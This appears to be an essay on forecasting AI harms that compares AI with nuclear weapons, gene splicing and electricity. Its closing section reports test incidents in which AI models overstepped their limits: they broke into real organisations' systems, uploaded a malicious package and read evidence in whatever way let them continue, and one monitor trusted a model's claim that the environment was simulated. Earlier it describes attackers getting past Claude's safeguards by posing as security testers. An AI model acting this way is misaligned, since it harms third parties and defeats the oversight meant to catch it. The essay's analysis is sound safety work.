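A harder test came in October 2026, after security researchers working with OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in PHP, a scripting language used by an estimated 70% of websites. PHP's developers released emergency repairs on 21 October (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, 2026). But news of the flaws had leaked early, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites because they feared that attackers with AI would strike before everyone had installed the repairs (TechTarget, *PHP2Shell postmortem*, 2026).

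Five days after the release, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). The people who found the flaws wanted to fix them, as the comparison with fuzzers predicts. The disruption came from the days between discovery and repair, which AI can make more dangerous by helping attackers work faster. The difficult transition that Carlini and colleagues expected has begun, but it is too early to tell whether defenders will gain in the end.

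### The 2018 forecast and what attackers did

Researchers forecast AI-assisted attacks long before these models existed. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues looked about five years ahead, reasoning from the attacks of the time. A criminal could send the same crude email to a million people or study one victim carefully, but could not study a million victims. The researchers expected AI to do the skilled work cheaply, so that more people could carry out such attacks, and against more targets.

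They also expected new kinds of attack, including some that would exploit weaknesses in the AI systems that organisations had begun to use.

The clearest example of AI doing the skilled work came in 2025, somewhat later than predicted. That November, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. The group got past Claude's safeguards partly by pretending to do legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. In July, Ukraine's computer emergency team had reported malware that queried a language model for instructions while it ran, and had linked it to Russian hackers.

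The Chinese group relied mostly on ordinary hacking tools that anyone could get. Someone relying on Venema and Farmer's argument that intruders already have better tools would therefore have missed the danger, because AI added labour. Claude also made mistakes, such as claiming to have found passwords that did not work, which limited how far the group could rely on it. Some outside researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for others to check its account. The harm occurred as projected, since AI reduced the skilled work an attack needed, but these cases don't show how much AI has increased the total number of successful attacks.

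A much more expensive attack followed in late October 2026, when hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism reported in November that, according to Binance's investigation, the preparation took months and included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

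The AI tool involved in the theft belonged to Binance. The security executive Ori Segal argued that it was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026). If he is right, the theft is poor evidence that AI makes attackers more capable, but it fits the less famous part of the 2018 forecast, which covered attacks on AI systems. Comparisons with SATAN and fuzzers would not have suggested this risk, because in those comparisons AI is a tool that people use against a target. A company that worried only about criminals with better tools could have overlooked the risk of attacks on an assistant with access to its own systems.

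## From nuclear weapons and gene splicing to AI catastrophe

In the attacks described so far, people used AI for their own ends. Some researchers fear a much larger harm, in which AI systems kill a great many people or permanently escape human control. Those who expect this often compare AI to nuclear weapons, which one physicist foresaw more than ten years before anyone built them. Sceptics can point to gene splicing, which alarmed leading biologists in the 1970s but turned out to be fairly safe.

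### Szilard's warning

In September 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently arrived in England, read a newspaper report of a speech by Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day. Rutherford had rejected the idea of using atomic energy for practical purposes, according to Hargittai's *Leo Szilard*. Szilard started looking for a way to do it. If a neutron struck an atom and made it release two neutrons, those two could strike two more atoms, and so on.

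Suppose each reaction leads, on average, to k further reactions. Starting from a single reaction:

reactions in round n = kⁿ

If each reaction triggers an average of 0.9 more (k = 0.9), the process dies out. If each triggers two (k = 2), round 81 contains about 2.4 × 10²⁴ reactions, roughly the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium.

Szilard had good evidence for part of his forecast. Physicists already knew that atomic nuclei held a great deal of energy, and his arithmetic was sound. But he knew of no element that could sustain a chain reaction. He patented the idea anyway and persuaded the British government to keep it secret, warning of explosives "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs". The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, explains that leading British physicists thought the scheme was unworkable. They were right about the reactions Szilard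 had in mind at the time.

Researchers found the missing piece in December 1938, when they discovered that a neutron could split a uranium atom. By mid-March 1939 Szilard, Enrico Fermi and their colleagues in New York had estimated that each split released about two neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5).

Physicists still disagreed about the danger. When Szilard first suggested keeping the work secret, Fermi replied "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both of them had wanted to be conservative, which Fermi took to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction and Szilard took to mean assuming that one would happen and taking precautions. Fermi, Niels Bohr and a rival team in Paris all doubted that anyone would build a bomb soon. Weart points out that they were right about the kind of bomb they imagined, which would have needed tons of natural uranium. Nobody had yet seriously considered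 separating the rare form of uranium that made a much smaller bomb possible. Six years later, the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

Szilard's forecast came true, but the war with thousands of nuclear weapons that people later came to fear has not happened. Anyone who predicts a worldwide catastrophe from AI by analogy with nuclear weapons is therefore reasoning from a danger that has not yet caused one.

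Szilard was right, but this gave him little control over events. Katja Grace studied his efforts for MIRI, an institute that works on the risks of advanced AI, which summarised her findings in *New report* (2015). Physicists held back many sensitive results at Szilard's urging, until Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris refused to suppress a paper. Its publication led several governments to start weapons programmes. Grace thinks Szilard probably slowed Germany's work, but that this may not have mattered, because Germany fell far behind the United States for other reasons.

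### The fears discussed at Asilomar

In 1972 Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford University joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg planned to put the new DNA into living bacteria but decided not to after another scientist raised concerns. A year later, a new method made it much easier to combine DNA from different organisms. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg called for a pause on some of these experiments, and scientists everywhere observed it. In February 1975 an international group met at Asilomar in California and agreed that the research could resume under safety guidelines.

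Grace (2015) explains in *The Asilomar Conference* that the scientists had little evidence. They worried that bacteria carrying cancer genes might infect laboratory workers and then the public. No past cases were similar enough to extrapolate from, so they relied on imagined scenarios and general arguments about evolution. One biologist, Bernard Davis, argued that natural selection would work against the new organisms. Scientists already knew that mutants tended to be feeble, which supported his argument. Judging the danger also required knowledge of infectious disease, which most participants probably lacked.

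No one observed the harm feared from gene splicing, more likely because the fears were mistaken than because the precautions prevented it. The precautions may deserve a little of the credit, because they forced researchers from other fields to learn how to handle microbes safely. But the weakened bacteria developed for these experiments were hardier than scientists had believed. The guidelines also became less strict over the years, and by 2015 they placed few constraints on the research. If the precautions had been preventing serious harm, some of it should have appeared as they were relaxed. Scientists also learned that DNA often moves between different organisms in nature, so the new combinations were less unusual than they had seemed.

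The pause may still have been justified. Many of the scientists who urged caution did not think a disaster was more likely than not. As with swine flu, it can make sense to guard against an unlikely harm if it would be enormous. Scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known better.

The verdict covers only accidents in research, because the organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda. Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy, complained that participants considered only the experiments they wanted to do and ignored commercial uses and misuse. According to Quartz, Berg noticed that scientists at the meeting acknowledged the risks of other people's experiments but not of their own.

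### What the two cases suggest about AI

Grace studied Asilomar to find out whether early work on AI safety was unrealistically ambitious. She found that gene splicing and AI were similar in several ways. The danger was new and hard to assess, and people might not be able to learn from their mistakes because a single one could be disastrous.

She also found two important differences. Leading biologists had organised Asilomar, while AI researchers rarely led efforts to reduce AI risk. The biologists were also dealing with experiments they could already do, while most AI safety work in 2015 concerned dangers at least 15 years away. Both differences have since shrunk. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best-known computer scientists, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI, and companies now look for dangerous behaviour in models they have already built.

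Szilard's story suggests that experts can wrongly dismiss a danger, and Asilomar that they can wrongly fear one, but two famous cases can't show how often either happens. Szilard is famous partly because the bomb worked, and few people remember inventors who warned of weapons that nobody could build.

The nuclear forecast was also easier to test than the gene-splicing one. Within months of learning that uranium atoms could split, physicists could estimate how many neutrons each split released, a number that a chain reaction depended on. The biologists at Asilomar had no such number to measure, and only years of experiments showed that their fears were mistaken. Predictions of AI catastrophe are more like theirs, because no single measurement would show whether a more capable system will escape human control. Experience may settle the question, but only if the early failures are small enough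 to recover from.

### Lessons about governing AI

Most scholars who compare AI with nuclear technology are looking for ways to govern AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works on this subject and sorts them into four problem areas. The table gives one example from each.

| Problem area | Nuclear precedent | Lesson proposed for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early development | The Baruch Plan, a failed proposal for international control of nuclear technology | Rivals will reject a plan that preserves one country's lead |
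| International security | Mutual assured destruction | Threats to one another's AI infrastructure could deter countries from seeking dominance |
| International institutions | The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites | An international body could set standards and check that countries follow them |
| Domestic safety rules | Regulation of nuclear power | Developers should have to show that risks stay below set limits |

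Critics object that AI is too different for these lessons to apply. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Inspectors can look for uranium, but software is easy to copy and hard to detect. Governments controlled nuclear technology from the start, while private companies are developing most AI. There is also less agreement about the danger, because AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima.

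Hatz replies that we can learn from the differences too. Nuclear inspections depend on physical materials and software offers little to inspect, so several researchers have proposed tracking the advanced chips used to train AI models instead. Comparing chips to nuclear materials also has limits, since chips aren't radioactive and tracking them does nothing about a trained model that someone has already released.

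Hatz's reply is convincing for governance, but it does not help with prediction. A diplomat can learn from the failure of the Baruch Plan whether or not AI is dangerous, but predicting harm from the nuclear case requires that AI and nuclear weapons share a cause of harm. The works in the review often justify the comparison by the scale of the harm AI could do, which assumes the danger instead of inferring it from nuclear history. The 43 works that draw on the nuclear case therefore should not be counted as 43 pieces of evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe. Ord (2022), who studied the development of the atomic bomb for lessons about AI, recommends treating its history "not as a map to one's destination" but as a source of hints.

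The nuclear danger came largely from governments that feared one another and kept building weapons. Countries competing over AI could behave similarly, so the comparison gives some support to forecasts of an AI arms race. It gives much less support to the forecast that AI will escape human control, because no nuclear weapon has ever acted on its own to complete a task.

### Electricity as the opposing precedent

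Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had correctly doubted that AI fakes would transform elections, prefer to compare AI with electricity and the internet. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they accept that AI may change the world as much as electricity did, but they expect the change to take decades and remain under human control.

Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, because they kept their machines lined up along the same central drive shaft. The large gains came about 40 years after the first power stations opened, once owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the work. Narayanan and Kapoor draw a similar distinction for AI between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Better models speed up the first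 stage, but the other two also depend on how quickly people can change their habits, workplaces and laws.

An AI system needs some form of power to do great damage. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to try a system on minor tasks first, notice its failures, and trust it with important tasks only once it is reliable. They therefore consider a catastrophe caused by an AI system with the wrong goals to be speculative, though they don't rule it out. They would rather make society more resilient to many kinds of failure than restrict access to powerful models.

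One objection is that software spreads much faster than electric motors did. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories, but a company can give millions of existing customers a new model overnight. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that asking a chatbot questions is very different from letting it run a hospital or a power grid, and that organisations have been much slower to let AI make decisions of the second kind.

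A harder objection to answer is that trying a system on minor tasks is a good safeguard only if its behaviour there shows how it will behave when the stakes are higher. Unlike an electric motor, an AI model may be able to detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Gradual adoption also doesn't protect against a system that causes damage in the laboratory, before anyone has adopted it.

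### How the comparison class decides the forecast

Forecasters call the group of past cases they use as a guide the comparison class, or reference class. A simple calculation shows how much depends on it:

forecast = (weight on electricity × risk if AI is like electricity) + (weight on nuclear weapons × risk if AI is like nuclear weapons)

Suppose two people agree that the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% if AI is like electricity and 10% if it is like nuclear weapons (both numbers are invented). If the first person gives electricity 90% of the weight and nuclear weapons 10%, she estimates the overall risk at about 1.1%. If the second weights them equally, he estimates it at about 5.1%, almost five times as high, even though they agree on the risk under each comparison. In both forecasts, more than nine-tenths of the risk comes from the comparison with nuclear weapons.

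Historical facts about electricity or the bomb can't settle how to weight the analogies, because the disagreement is about what kind of thing AI is. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares AI to nuclear technology in its worst possible outcomes, to the Industrial Revolution in its effects on work, and to personal computers and the internet in how it spreads, without choosing among them. Each comparison is reasonable, but together they fit almost any outcome, so they make a poor forecast.

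His five tests for whether AI is still following the usual pattern are more useful, because they ask about causes:

- Can researchers still predict how well new models will perform?
- Do AI systems substantially improve themselves without human oversight?
- Do audits and incident reports reduce harm?
- Do computing power, energy and data still limit progress?
- Can workplaces, schools and the law adapt within years, or does AI overwhelm them within months?

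Makrehchi also argues that no technology in history has ended normal life, since societies eventually absorbed even the largest upheavals. But if a technology had wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to record it, so the historical record is weaker evidence about the risk of extinction than about the risk of smaller disasters, which leave survivors to describe them.

### Systems that go beyond their instructions

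Electricity and nuclear weapons offer no precedent for a tool that finds its own way to complete a task, using methods its operators would have forbidden. The closest case in computing may be the Morris worm of 1988. A student released a program that copied itself between computers, and a design error made it spread so aggressively that it disabled thousands of them. Its author did not intend this, but the worm followed fixed instructions and could not invent a new plan when one failed. A better comparison in that respect, though not a technological one, is an employee who breaks the law to meet a target.

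In 2026 AI models did something similar during safety tests. Anthropic had given its Claude models "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice network and retrieve hidden information. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company running the tests, had left them connected, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). After OpenAI disclosed that its own models had entered the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during testing, Anthropic searched its records and found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems.

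Anthropic published an assessment of the incidents in September. It examined three of them in depth, each involving a different model:

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not.
- An internal research model concluded that it was using a copy of the entire internet. It stopped its attack when it realised that the systems were real.
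- Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company, but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack because the company had the same name as the fictional target.

Some observers saw the incidents mainly as failures of containment. Ross McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, argued after the first disclosures that security practices known for three decades would still decide the outcome in such cases. In September, The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* said that the cause was "not a model deciding to break out". Properly isolated tests would indeed have kept the models from reaching real companies.

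That explains how the models got out, but not what they did next. In July, Anthropic had also described the incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models seemed to mistake the real internet for part of the exercise. It changed its view after rerunning parts of the tests with edited evidence. When the evidence that the systems were real was made clearer, Mythos 5 mentioned possible harm more often but usually attacked anyway. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their task recklessly and interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue.

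In the four incidents, the company found no attempt to conceal what the models had done, no coordination between models, and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 test runs. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access in those tests.

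The incidents weaken the argument that gradual adoption will keep people safe. Three of the models were either in pre-release testing or never planned for release, so they did damage before any customer had decided whether to trust them. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks had not led it to expect misbehaviour this serious. One of its monitoring systems would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it too accepted the model's written claim that everything was simulated. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read this reasoning and about 50% when it could not.

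Other results support Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The failures were small enough to learn from, and Anthropic used them to improve its tests and monitoring. When Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took seriously harmful actions about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic doesn't know how well this result predicts behaviour outside a test.

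No one can yet judge whether AI will cause a catastrophe. The four incidents show that a model can pursue an assigned task by means its operators never intended, which is part of what people fear. To escape human control permanently, a system would also have to keep going after people tried to stop it. In the incident with the internal research model, the attack ended once the model identified its target as real, but when Anthropic reran that moment, the model usually continued the attack.
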